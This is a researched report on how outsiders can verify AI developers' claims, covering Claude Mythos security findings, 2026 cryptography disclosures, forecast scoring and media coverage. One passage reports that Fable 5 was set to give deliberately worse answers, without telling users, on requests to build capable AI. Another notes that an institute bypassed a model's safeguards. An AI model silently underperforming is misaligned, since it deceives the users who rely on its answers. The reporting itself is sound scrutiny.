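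Counting repairs was another way to check Anthropic's claims. Ten days after the announcement, a reader of Schneier's essay wrote that there had been no flood of urgent fixes, and so no evidence for them. It was too early to tell, because companies usually repair a flaw before they publicise it. By November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) had reported that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers.

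About 4% of the 5,083 flaws in the ledger had therefore been through the whole process. The total fits Anthropic's claim to have found "thousands", although a reported flaw is not necessarily a confirmed one. The small number of fixes is harder to interpret. Maintainers may have had far more reports than they could handle, in which case the model was as able as Anthropic said but the benefits were slow to arrive. Or they may have judged many of the reports unimportant, in which case Schneier was right to ask about false alarms.

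#### Was the later release proof of hype?

In June, about two months after the announcement, Anthropic released two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Marcus took this as proof that the alarm had been for show. He argued that the world had not ended, that Anthropic's valuation had risen, and that the model had become safe enough to sell just as companies were cutting their AI budgets. He wrote that anyone could use it "for the right price".

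According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were identical underneath, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners. Requests to Fable 5, the public version, went through classifiers, which are programs that flag requests on dangerous subjects. If someone asked about cybersecurity, Fable 5 either refused or passed the request to an older and weaker model. So the public did not get the ability that Anthropic had warned about in April, at least as long as the classifiers worked.

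The precautions may not always have worked. Anthropic warned that they were imperfect, and the AI Security Institute had quickly bypassed OpenAI's protections on GPT-5.5 that spring. Still, Anthropic could have changed its mind for reasons other than publicity, since a filtered version was available in June but not in April, and its partners had had two months to make repairs.

Marcus's pattern of scare, hype and release doesn't show whether a company was sincere about holding a model back, because an eventual release is about equally likely either way. A sincere company will usually release the model once it has better safeguards, and a cynical one will do so once it has had the publicity. The way Anthropic released its model is better evidence, since a company interested only in attention would have had little reason to annoy paying customers by blocking a whole field of work. DeepLearning.AI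 called the split between the two versions reasonable, even though its founder, Andrew Ng, has often complained about alarmism in the industry.

The cost of the delay also counts in Anthropic's favour, though nobody outside the company knows how large it was. 80,000 Hours estimated billions of dollars in lost revenue, but the announcement may also have led investors to value the company more highly, as Marcus suggested. Safeguards therefore seem to explain the June release better than a publicity stunt does, though the release doesn't show that Anthropic had judged the danger correctly in April.

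Anthropic damaged its credibility in a different way that month. At first, it had Fable 5 give deliberately worse answers, without telling the user, when someone asked for help building highly capable AI. The company had disclosed this in the system card, but customers who hadn't read the card wouldn't have known. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had praised Anthropic's handling of Mythos in April, called the practice "shockingly hostile". Anthropic quickly changed it so that users would know when the model was refusing a request or handing it to a weaker model.

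### The July 2026 cryptography results

In late July, Anthropic published two findings about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Its researchers made both using Mythos Preview, the model the company would not release.

The more important finding concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving that a message or website is genuine). Its designers had built it to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate for a future American standard and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos found a faster attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack cut the expected work needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, and no one was using HAWK yet.

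The other finding concerned AES, the cipher that encrypts much of the world's data. AES scrambles a message in repeated rounds, ten in the version Anthropic studied, and researchers often practise on weaker versions with fewer rounds. Mythos made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. But an attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which is impossible in practice. Anthropic said that neither finding required anyone to change their software.

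Anthropic published a full paper on each attack, working code for HAWK and a record of the model's reasoning about AES. It had told HAWK's designers in June, consulted academics, and given advance copies to the US government and industry partners. A sceptic could run the HAWK code to see whether it recovered a secret key. The AES attack is still far too slow to run, so experts had to check the argument line by line. The model, Mythos, had developed that attack in a week, but two Anthropic researchers who were not specialists in cryptography needed nearly a month to feel confident that it was correct.

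Even full publication doesn't let everyone check a claim immediately, but it did let cryptographers decide for themselves that the HAWK attack mattered a good deal and the AES attack much less. The papers also gave outsiders, who still couldn't use Mythos, some evidence of its ability, since it had found something in HAWK that human reviewers had missed. Because this was a mathematical result, it supported Anthropic's general picture of the model's ability but did not confirm the individual claims from April about software flaws.

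In the July post, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found weaknesses in cryptography that was in use. It presented this as a question for the future, though it may already have been a practical one. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies had been talking privately to the US government about their progress on such mathematics since the summer. Anthropic and OpenAI have declined to say exactly when they made their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell what Anthropic knew when it wrote the post.

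### The December 2026 disclosure

The next alarm began with a rumour after Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers new work on lattices in November. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind the encryption standards that governments have chosen to resist quantum computers. On 26 November the journal Nature published a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough, according to Knodel's (2026) *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. Knodel writes that a website then appeared for a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, listing eminent cryptographers and promising a statement, and that people took the group's existence as a sign of catastrophe.

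On 30 November Anthropic published the lattice work, and the review group published its assessment at the same time. The group concluded that the proposed attack would take more computation than already known attacks, so it did not threaten the standards. Knodel thought everyone should have waited. The rumours had run for several days, but they were wrong about this result, and anyone could now see why.

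#### Two official messages on one day

On 2 December the NSA, the US agency responsible for codebreaking and for protecting government secrets, issued a joint statement with two other federal cybersecurity bodies. They said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptography currently in use" but did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". They did not name any algorithm.

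The NSA issued its own notice that day, calling the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). The agency also told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant standards. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two messages, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

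The agencies' two documents may be consistent. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*, report the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. A military secret may need protection for decades, so its owner should hurry even if nobody can break the encryption this year. Someone checking a bank balance has much less to worry about. But the agencies left readers to work this out for themselves, and many did not. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, went well beyond the NSA's notice. The agency had told operators to remove several methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use, but had not said that anyone had broken them.

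Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publicly supported the government's advice that day (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). The companies did not say whose discoveries had prompted the advice.

#### Confirmation from Britain

The strongest public evidence that the discovery was real came the next day from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports a briefing by Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's chief technology officer. Whitehouse said the discovery was new and valid, affected algorithms in current use, and was unrelated to the lattice work. He also said that there was no immediate threat, that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and that the public should not worry about their bank accounts.

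Whitehouse's agency sells no AI models and gains nothing from a rise in Anthropic's valuation, so its statement is stronger evidence than another statement from a developer would be. But it was not a fully independent check, because the agency had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not explain how it had decided that the result was correct. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer. The public could reasonably become much more confident that some weakness existed, but learned little about how serious it was.

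#### What people guessed

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that everyone who could explain the discovery was keeping quiet. NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards in the United States, posted a short statement on 3 December that named no algorithm and did not seem to address the secret findings. Soghoian understood that the outside experts who knew the details had promised secrecy and risked losing access to the biggest event of their careers if they spoke.

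Other people tried to fill in the missing details. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, called the findings a big deal and advised people to assume that both main kinds of encryption on today's web were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the advice. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the methods the NSA had told operators to remove that the discovery might be an attack on elliptic curves, a common basis for digital signatures. Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one widely used curve was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from other people. They can call a method broken as soon as someone finds an attack faster than its designers promised, even if the attack would still take centuries.

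VandeHei's sources gave yet another version, saying that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this work, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them had. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too advised businesses to upgrade quickly.

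#### What happened to bitcoin

Bitcoin uses elliptic curves to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, so its holders had particular reason to worry. On 3 December its price fell about 13% to as low as $50,926, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, attributed a significant part of the selling to fear about cryptography. Early on 5 December the price dropped below $41,000, about half its level a month before, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). That week the whole cryptocurrency market lost around $200 billion in one 24-hour period.

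The disclosure does not account for all of this fall. Bitcoin had closed near $59,600 on 1 December, the day before the official warning. If it was worth about $82,000 in early November, at least half of the fall had already happened. The National's *Bitcoin hits 34-month low after AI encryption call* (2026) links the earlier decline to a $6.3 billion breach at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Rumours about encryption, which began in late November, may also have contributed.

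On the morning of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI finally acknowledged that the discoveries were theirs. They said in a joint statement that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 within three minutes, but lost the whole gain by mid-afternoon. One afternoon's trading is weak evidence about trust, but the statement did not restore confidence among the people with the most money at stake. It could hardly have done so, because it did not make clear whether bitcoin was affected.

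#### Whether the companies cried wolf

Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, describes the episode as one of a series. In October, people feared that flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, would bring down the internet, but the flaws turned out to be much harder to exploit than early warnings suggested. Each time rumours spread, prominent people make them worse, and then companies and officials explain that the discovery is less dire than rumoured. Sabin worries that fewer people will believe the next warning, even though it might be justified.

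This is a fair worry, but the fable is about false alarms, and British officials have confirmed this discovery. The companies' joint statement was also much calmer than the posts by Prince or Elon Musk. Prince later deleted a post suggesting that the findings were worse than a break of RSA-2048, a standard that protects much of the web, and Musk also tried to calm the markets. The companies are only partly to blame for the silence that made room for such posts. They said they had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, and according to VandeHei, the NSA issued its warning sooner than they had expected.

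Anthropic and OpenAI also moved up the date for switching their own systems to the new encryption standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. They would have had to switch eventually, so the added burden is doing it in a hurry. Still, replacing encryption across a large company is a lot of work to do for publicity, which suggests that they believe their own findings. Outsiders will be able to check some of the results, because anyone who connects to a website can tell what kind of encryption it uses.

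No one has yet published a poll on whether the episode changed public trust in either company.

### How soon and how fully outsiders could check

| Case | What outsiders could check on the day | When they could check the main claim | What they still could not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | A paper, chosen samples and a small version | After six months with a copy, and nine with the original | Whether an immediate release would have done harm |
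| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Test scores and chosen examples | Partners could at once. The public got a related model after two months, with its security abilities blocked | How many false alarms the model had raised |
| HAWK and AES, July 2026 | Full papers, and working code for HAWK | At once for HAWK, and after weeks of expert work for AES | Little of importance |
| Weaknesses in current cryptography, December 2026 | Nothing technical | Not yet, though British officials have confirmed the discovery | Which algorithms are affected, and how badly |

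Claims that outsiders could check quickly caused less trouble. Any alarm over HAWK or the lattice work was brief, because cryptographers could read the papers and judge how much the findings mattered. With Mythos and the December weaknesses, people had to choose whom to believe, and the argument soon turned to Anthropic's motives.

But Anthropic could publish everything in July because no one was using HAWK and the AES attack was useless in practice. If the December weaknesses are real, publishing them would help attackers target anyone who has not yet upgraded. Companies will therefore tend to disclose less about their more serious findings, and people who believe only what outsiders can check will miss some of the most serious warnings. Two governments have treated the December claim as true, although it was the hardest of the four to check.

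Testing what a model can do also doesn't settle whether its developer was right to hold it back. By the end of 2019 anyone could test GPT-2's writing, but no test could show what spammers would have done with it if OpenAI had released it in February. An absence of harm could mean either that the precaution worked or that the danger was imaginary. In GPT-2's case, others could copy the model within months, so people could see that little happened without the precaution.

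The December weaknesses may eventually be easier to judge, because a mathematical attack either works or fails. Once most systems have moved to the new standards, Anthropic and OpenAI could publish their methods with much less risk, and cryptographers could work out how serious the threat had been. The companies did not promise in their joint statement to publish the methods.

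## How accurate have developers' forecasts been?

Some of the dates that AI developers set in their public forecasts have passed. Elon Musk was wrong about when AI would outdo any human. Dario Amodei expected AI to write nearly all code much sooner than it did, though he was right that AI would write more of it. OpenAI met a goal for automating its own research, but the company made that assessment itself. Developers have made too few clear forecasts for anyone to rank the companies by accuracy, partly because executives often word their predictions so that no result could contradict them.

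### How to score a forecast

People can score a forecast only if it states a date, what result would count as success, and how probable the forecaster thought that result was. A forecaster who gives no date can always ask for more time, and readers can't tell a firm prediction from speculation unless it comes with a probability.

Forecasters often use a measure called the Brier score:

B = (1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

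The Brier score measures a forecaster's accuracy as the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. If an executive gives ten events a 90% chance each and seven of them happen, the seven successes add 0.01 each and the three failures add 0.81 each, for an average of 0.25. The executive was right most of the time, but overconfidence made the score no better than always answering 50%. A forecast of 70% for each event would have scored 0.21.

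Forecasters can also give a range of dates. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* explains that a date given with 50% confidence should be too early about as often as too late. In 2016, 352 AI experts gave dates for a series of milestones. Of the 12 that Asterisk checked, the experts were too early on six and too late on six. Only one result fell outside their 90% ranges, about what one would expect from 12 forecasts.

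Company leaders rarely give probabilities. They say that something "may" happen or is "plausible", which no outcome can prove false. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that public debates about AI are full of bold claims but rarely produce forecasts precise enough to turn out false. To address this, the panel collects precise forecasts from 339 experts every month.

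Forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI) are especially hard to score. The term usually means AI that can do most of what people can do, but there is no generally agreed definition. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", but he didn't say there what the traditional understanding was (reproduced in peberanek, 2025, *AI a velká očekávání (3)*). Musk began one forecast with "If you define AGI as smarter than the smartest human", according to Tangermann in the news site Futurism. This is clearer, but people would still have to agree on how to compare a model that knows more than anyone alive with a person who can run a business. A company with an easy definition and a critic with a harder one could disagree about whether AGI has arrived even if both had their facts right.

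### Forecasts that have come due

| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Roughly true in programming, but "may" could not fail |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The same agents may "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Unclear, because he named no measure |
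| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months (Fortune's paraphrase) | June to September 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | In 12 months, possibly "a world where AI is writing essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Did not happen, but he said only "may" |
| Sam Altman, October 2025 | "by September of next year, we have an intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own assessment |
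| Ajeya Cotra of METR, January 2026 | Longest time horizon of about 24 hours | End of 2026 | Slightly too cautious: 27 hours by November, on newer tasks |
| FutureSearch, August 2026 | Only a 10% chance of Gemini 4 Argon's release by about March 2027 | March 2027 | Too cautious: released in October 2026 |

Musk's 2024 forecast that AI would be smarter than humans by 2025 failed on any ordinary reading. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reported that this was sooner than he had previously predicted. Marcus offered him a $1 million bet against it, and another sceptic, Damion Hankejh, raised the offer to $10 million. Musk did not reply, and his staff did not answer The Wall Street Journal's questions about it. A bet would have been useful to others too, because the two sides would have had to agree on what "smarter" meant. *Elon Musk Predicts AGI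 by 2026* (Gizmodo, 2025) reported that, with a few weeks of 2025 left, Musk was saying his company xAI might achieve AGI as soon as 2026.

Fortune (2025) took Amodei's forecast, which he made at the Council on Foreign Relations, to cover everyone's code. On that reading, the forecast was far off. A month after he made it, Google put AI's share of its new code at more than 30%. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* more charitably applied the forecast only to Anthropic. Seven months after the forecast, press reports said that AI was writing 90% of the code there, but the post's author doubted it.

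A forecast can be vague even when it gives a percentage. *Google's Gemini Code Assist*, a critical review of Google's figures, notes that code "generated by AI" might mean whole programs or just the end of a line that the computer suggested and an engineer accepted. A company could therefore reach 90% AI-generated code early or late, depending on how it counts.

Still, Amodei was right about where programming was heading. By autumn 2026 AI was writing more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His March 2025 forecast had the change coming too soon, but a programmer who believed it would have been better prepared than one who dismissed it.

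OpenAI's goal of building an automated research intern was more precise than most. When Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced it in a livestream, The Information called the prediction "very specific". Altman called it only "plausible", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

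Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result itself. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It doesn't settle whether OpenAI met its goal, since it also counts time that agents spend on useless experiments.

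METR's tests offer better support. In November, METR measured a time horizon of 27 hours, or a little over three eight-hour working days, in tests of public models. A model completes tasks of that length only half the time, but OpenAI had not promised that its intern would be reliable. OpenAI probably met its goal, at least for tasks with clear instructions. The harder half of the forecast, "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, is not yet due.

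Altman's remark about agents is the hardest of these to judge. Programmers were handing work to coding agents by the end of 2025, so agents had joined one part of the workforce. Whether agents had materially changed what companies produced depends on which companies and how much change counts as material.

Forecasters have also been too cautious. In August 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch predicted that Google's next big model was a long way off. This was reasonable, since Fortune (2026) reported that month that an earlier model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed three release deadlines. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, five months before the earliest date in FutureSearch's 80% range. Three days later, FutureSearch (2026) assessed its error and left its original reasoning on the page. The company was right that Google was behind, since Argon entered one independent ranking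 in ninth place.

Dated forecasts by developers that proved too cautious are harder to find. Reporters have little reason to write up a chief executive who expects modest progress, and rivals have little reason to bring it up later. Amodei has reviewed his own expectations only loosely. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had progressed roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", but that he wasn't sure he would have predicted "the specific direction of code". A margin of a year or two is modest for a ten-year forecast, but so wide for a six-month forecast that almost any result would fit.

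### The Erdős problems

In October 2025 OpenAI staff made a claim about something a model had already done, and outsiders disproved it within days. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many unsolved problems. According to Sherwood News, the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a database of 1,103 of them, with references to any solutions published in academic papers.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* follows the claim as it grew. Mark Sellke, a mathematician, posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades.

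Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, joked that OpenAI's staff had been "Hoisted by their own GPTards". According to The Decoder, the researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted their mistake.

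Sellke's wording was accurate for readers who knew what "listed as open" meant. Weil's was false, and the error favoured OpenAI. He may well have misunderstood the post he was passing on, since it would be odd to lie about a list whose owner could correct him the same day.

Some critics then read too much into the correction. In *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had copied answers off the internet, and took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was getting "fuzzier". But it is useful to mathematicians when a model finds an obscure proof that the database's keeper had overlooked, and a false boast about a model is weak evidence of what the model will do next.

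A year later mathematicians had good reason to take such claims more seriously. In November 2026 a startup called Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model not available to the public to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. Bloom had learned of the claim about his own problems from a boast he had to correct, but Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, announced this proof himself on his blog. Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, had certified it, and human experts had understood the argument. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis that month. On 2 December Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, with a five-page paper whose formal version passed computer checks, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

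People can now ask for a checkable proof before deciding whether to believe a developer, and developers have been able to supply one. However, a proof checker such as Lean would not have caught Weil's mistake. The ten solutions he announced were presumably correct, but they weren't new, and Lean checks only whether a proof is correct. Someone like Bloom still has to search the literature for earlier solutions when a problem is lesser known, though not when it is as famous as the Riemann hypothesis.

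### Do insiders see further?

Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote in their December 2024 essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* that industry leaders "don't have a good track record of predicting AI developments". The essay came just after news reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. At the time, many insiders who had said that bigger models would keep getting better were publicly changing their minds.

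They gave the example of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in a passage that the blogger jsr6720 quotes with approval in *AI Hype machine*. They say Sutskever had an incentive to talk up ever-larger models while OpenAI needed to raise money for them, and then to say that the approach was running out of data once he ran a startup with much less money than its rivals. This account of his motives is plausible, but it would fit almost anything he said, so it doesn't show that he was wrong either time.

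Insiders see results months before anyone else, which is the usual reply to doubts about their forecasts. Buck of Redwood Research put the advantage at about two and a half months. That should help with forecasts about the next quarter but do little for those about the next two years.

FutureSearch's miss illustrates when the advantage helps, since anyone at Google who was working on Argon in August presumably knew that it would not take until March. But Amodei's 90% forecast counts against the reply. It had the shortest time horizon of the developers' forecasts in the table and concerned a kind of work his own staff did every day, yet it seems to have failed even at his own company. Musk was looking 20 months ahead, where inside knowledge would have been little use anyway.

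OpenAI's success with its research intern is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because the company was forecasting its own work. A company can put more staff and computers into a goal it has announced, and it can interpret the goal generously when the date arrives.

In late 2024, insiders knew early that the next models were in trouble, and reports of this seem to have been true. But anyone who concluded that AI progress was about to slow was wrong, because METR's time horizons grew faster in 2025 than in 2024. Insiders can learn a result early and still misjudge what it means. Narayanan and colleagues could cite this as another case of insiders misjudging the future, although the mistake here was to underestimate progress, and their essay is more often cited against optimists.

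The table supports Narayanan and colleagues on bold claims with short deadlines, and it supports their critics on what a company is about to release. It can't support much more than that, because it lists forecasts that people remember for being bold or for failing. Such a list will contain a higher proportion of failures than a list of all the forecasts executives have made.

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 29 predictions from 1950 to 2025, one per person, all chosen because they failed. Its subtitle is therefore misleading when it says that in the last ten years "12 of 29 named forecasters" set deadlines that passed unmet. This sounds like a failure rate of 41%, but 12 is just the number of failures on the list from the most recent decade. The list does include the useful observation that recent forecasters were seldom wrong about the direction and erred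 mainly by being too confident or setting too short a deadline, which fits Amodei well.

A list of only the forecasts that came true would be as uninformative as a list of only the failures. A fair test would start with a fixed group of people and a fixed period, collect every dated forecast they made in that period, and only then check the results. It would also require the forecasts' original wording. When Open Philanthropy (2016) investigated the belief that people have always over-hyped AI, its researcher tracked down the sources of many famous predictions to read them in context.

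It is too early to tell whether executives or other experts are right. Gizmodo reports that Murphy and colleagues' panel expected much slower progress than technology leaders had promised, but most of the disputed dates are still in the future. In 2026, several careful outsiders found that their own forecasts had underestimated the pace of progress.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its own pace

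A developer's present progress should be easier to describe accurately than to forecast, but Google DeepMind seemed to give two different accounts of its own within seven weeks. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and that AI had automated some parts of the research but people remained involved. On 29 November, the Financial Times published an interview in which the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains and faster releases.

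Part of the difference is in what people mean by "recursive self-improvement". Fortune (2026) explained in September that the term strictly means a model that improves its own code and produces ever more capable versions of itself. Many developers do something milder, using one generation of models to help build the next while people supervise. Kavukcuoglu seems to have meant the milder version. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it covers AI that helps researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

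"End-to-end" matters too. If AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest limits the gain:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the work that AI speeds up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole. Suppose writing code takes 20 days of a 100-day research project (f = 0.2), and AI makes it five times as fast (s = 5). The coding now takes four days and the project takes 84, so S is about 1.19. Engineers would feel that their work had changed completely, but a manager could fairly report that the project had not sped up much. Google's own figures are consistent with this. The News International reports that the share of code changes in which AI did roughly three-quarters of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, yet 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

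AI could also be a major factor in progress even if progress isn't speeding up. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a lab might need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. Faster releases don't necessarily mean faster progress either, because a company can release several versions of one advance in quick succession. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but they were variants that traded speed against depth in different ways.

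The two accounts' explanations are harder to reconcile. In October, according to Decrypt, Google credited Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment in the organisation. In November, Kavukcuoglu gave much of the credit for the lab's gains to AI. Three of the four models came out after the October report, so the balance of causes may have shifted, but five weeks is a short time for that.

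The two audiences may explain the change of emphasis. In a safety report, rapid acceleration would raise the question of whether Google needed stronger precautions. In a financial newspaper, it would suggest that the lab was catching up after losing ground to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Alphabet, Google's parent, had good reason to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in a year. Google could give each audience a different impression without saying anything false, by choosing which true thing to stress. METR found a similar problem at Anthropic, whose August report had understated how much its research was speeding up.

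Both of Google's statements could be true, but only if "major factor" is a fairly modest claim. Kavukcuoglu could make the claim easier to judge by estimating how much later the Gemini 4 models would have arrived without AI's help.

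## How do news media report developers' claims?

Few people read a system card or a safety report. Most learn about a new model from a reporter, who decides which of the developer's claims to repeat, whom else to ask and how doubtful to sound. Studies of this coverage consistently find that many of the people quoted come from technology companies, but they differ on whether the coverage is too enthusiastic or too gloomy. Part of the problem is that many of the studies measure tone, which is weak evidence of whether the reporter believed the company.

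### How researchers measure coverage

In a content analysis, researchers collect a sample of news items and sort them by fixed rules, for example by who is speaking or whether the tone is positive. For their content analysis, *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) searched eight newspapers for "artificial intelligence" and its German equivalents. They chose one quality paper and one tabloid from each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The search covered two years, ending 13 days before the launch of ChatGPT, and found 2,594 articles. They left out the abbreviation "AI" because it brought in too many irrelevant results, such as authors' initials, so they will have missed articles that used only the abbreviation.

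Eleven trained coders then read the articles. They noted each interpretation of AI, which researchers call a frame, and who offered it. One frame might be that AI will make a country richer, another that nobody fully understands how AI works. The coders dropped articles that mentioned AI without interpreting it, which left 1,588.

Coders also have to show that they apply the rules in the same way. Zai and colleagues tested this on 110 articles, using a score called kappa that allows for lucky agreement:

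κ = (A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here A is the share of decisions on which coders agree, and k is the number of categories. People guessing at random among eight types of speaker would agree one time in eight, which gives a kappa of zero. Perfect agreement gives 1. The coders scored 0.72 on the type of speaker, which means they agreed about 76% of the time. That is respectable for this kind of work, but they still disagreed often enough that a gap of one or two percentage points between groups of speakers means little.

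By this method, journalists offered 62.6% of the frames, business people 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%. When Zai and colleagues then used a computer to count the named people and organisations that were the subjects of sentences, politicians had the largest share, at 32.8%. The second count includes a minister who opens a laboratory without saying anything about AI, but it usually leaves out reporters who explain AI in their own words, because they rarely name themselves. Whether politicians appear to dominate AI news or barely feature in it therefore depends on which method the researchers used.

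Counting sources has another weakness in stories about frontier developers, because it usually groups everyone from technology companies together. A researcher classifying sources would probably use the label "industry" for both the Cisco executive who praised Claude Mythos and the head of a security company who complained that nobody could assess Anthropic's claims.

Samples can also draw heavily on one outlet. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares coverage of AI risks in several countries, and 803 of its 2,114 British articles came from The Guardian. Its findings about British coverage therefore largely reflect one left-leaning newspaper.

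### From product launches to warnings

Before chatbots became popular, AI news was largely business news. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, examined eight months of reporting by six British outlets and concluded that it often amplified companies' self-interested claims. Nielsen reports in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that nearly 60% of the articles concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements, and that 33% of the sources came from industry. Academics made up about 17% of the sources, according to the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about economics and geopolitics, and left-leaning ones more about ethics and discrimination.

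Reporters can be sceptical when they cover a product launch, but the company chooses the subject and the day. A reporter who has only an afternoon to write the story may find no one outside the company who knows much about the product.

Nielsen found the same pattern in other research. A Canadian team reported that established news organisations quoted very few critics of AI, and a review of 30 studies found that most described coverage as largely positive and focused on economics. Most of this work predates the boom in generative AI.

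*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's launch with the six months after. It covers 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it. A program labelled the kinds of situation described in each sentence that mentioned AI, such as someone making a statement or giving a warning.

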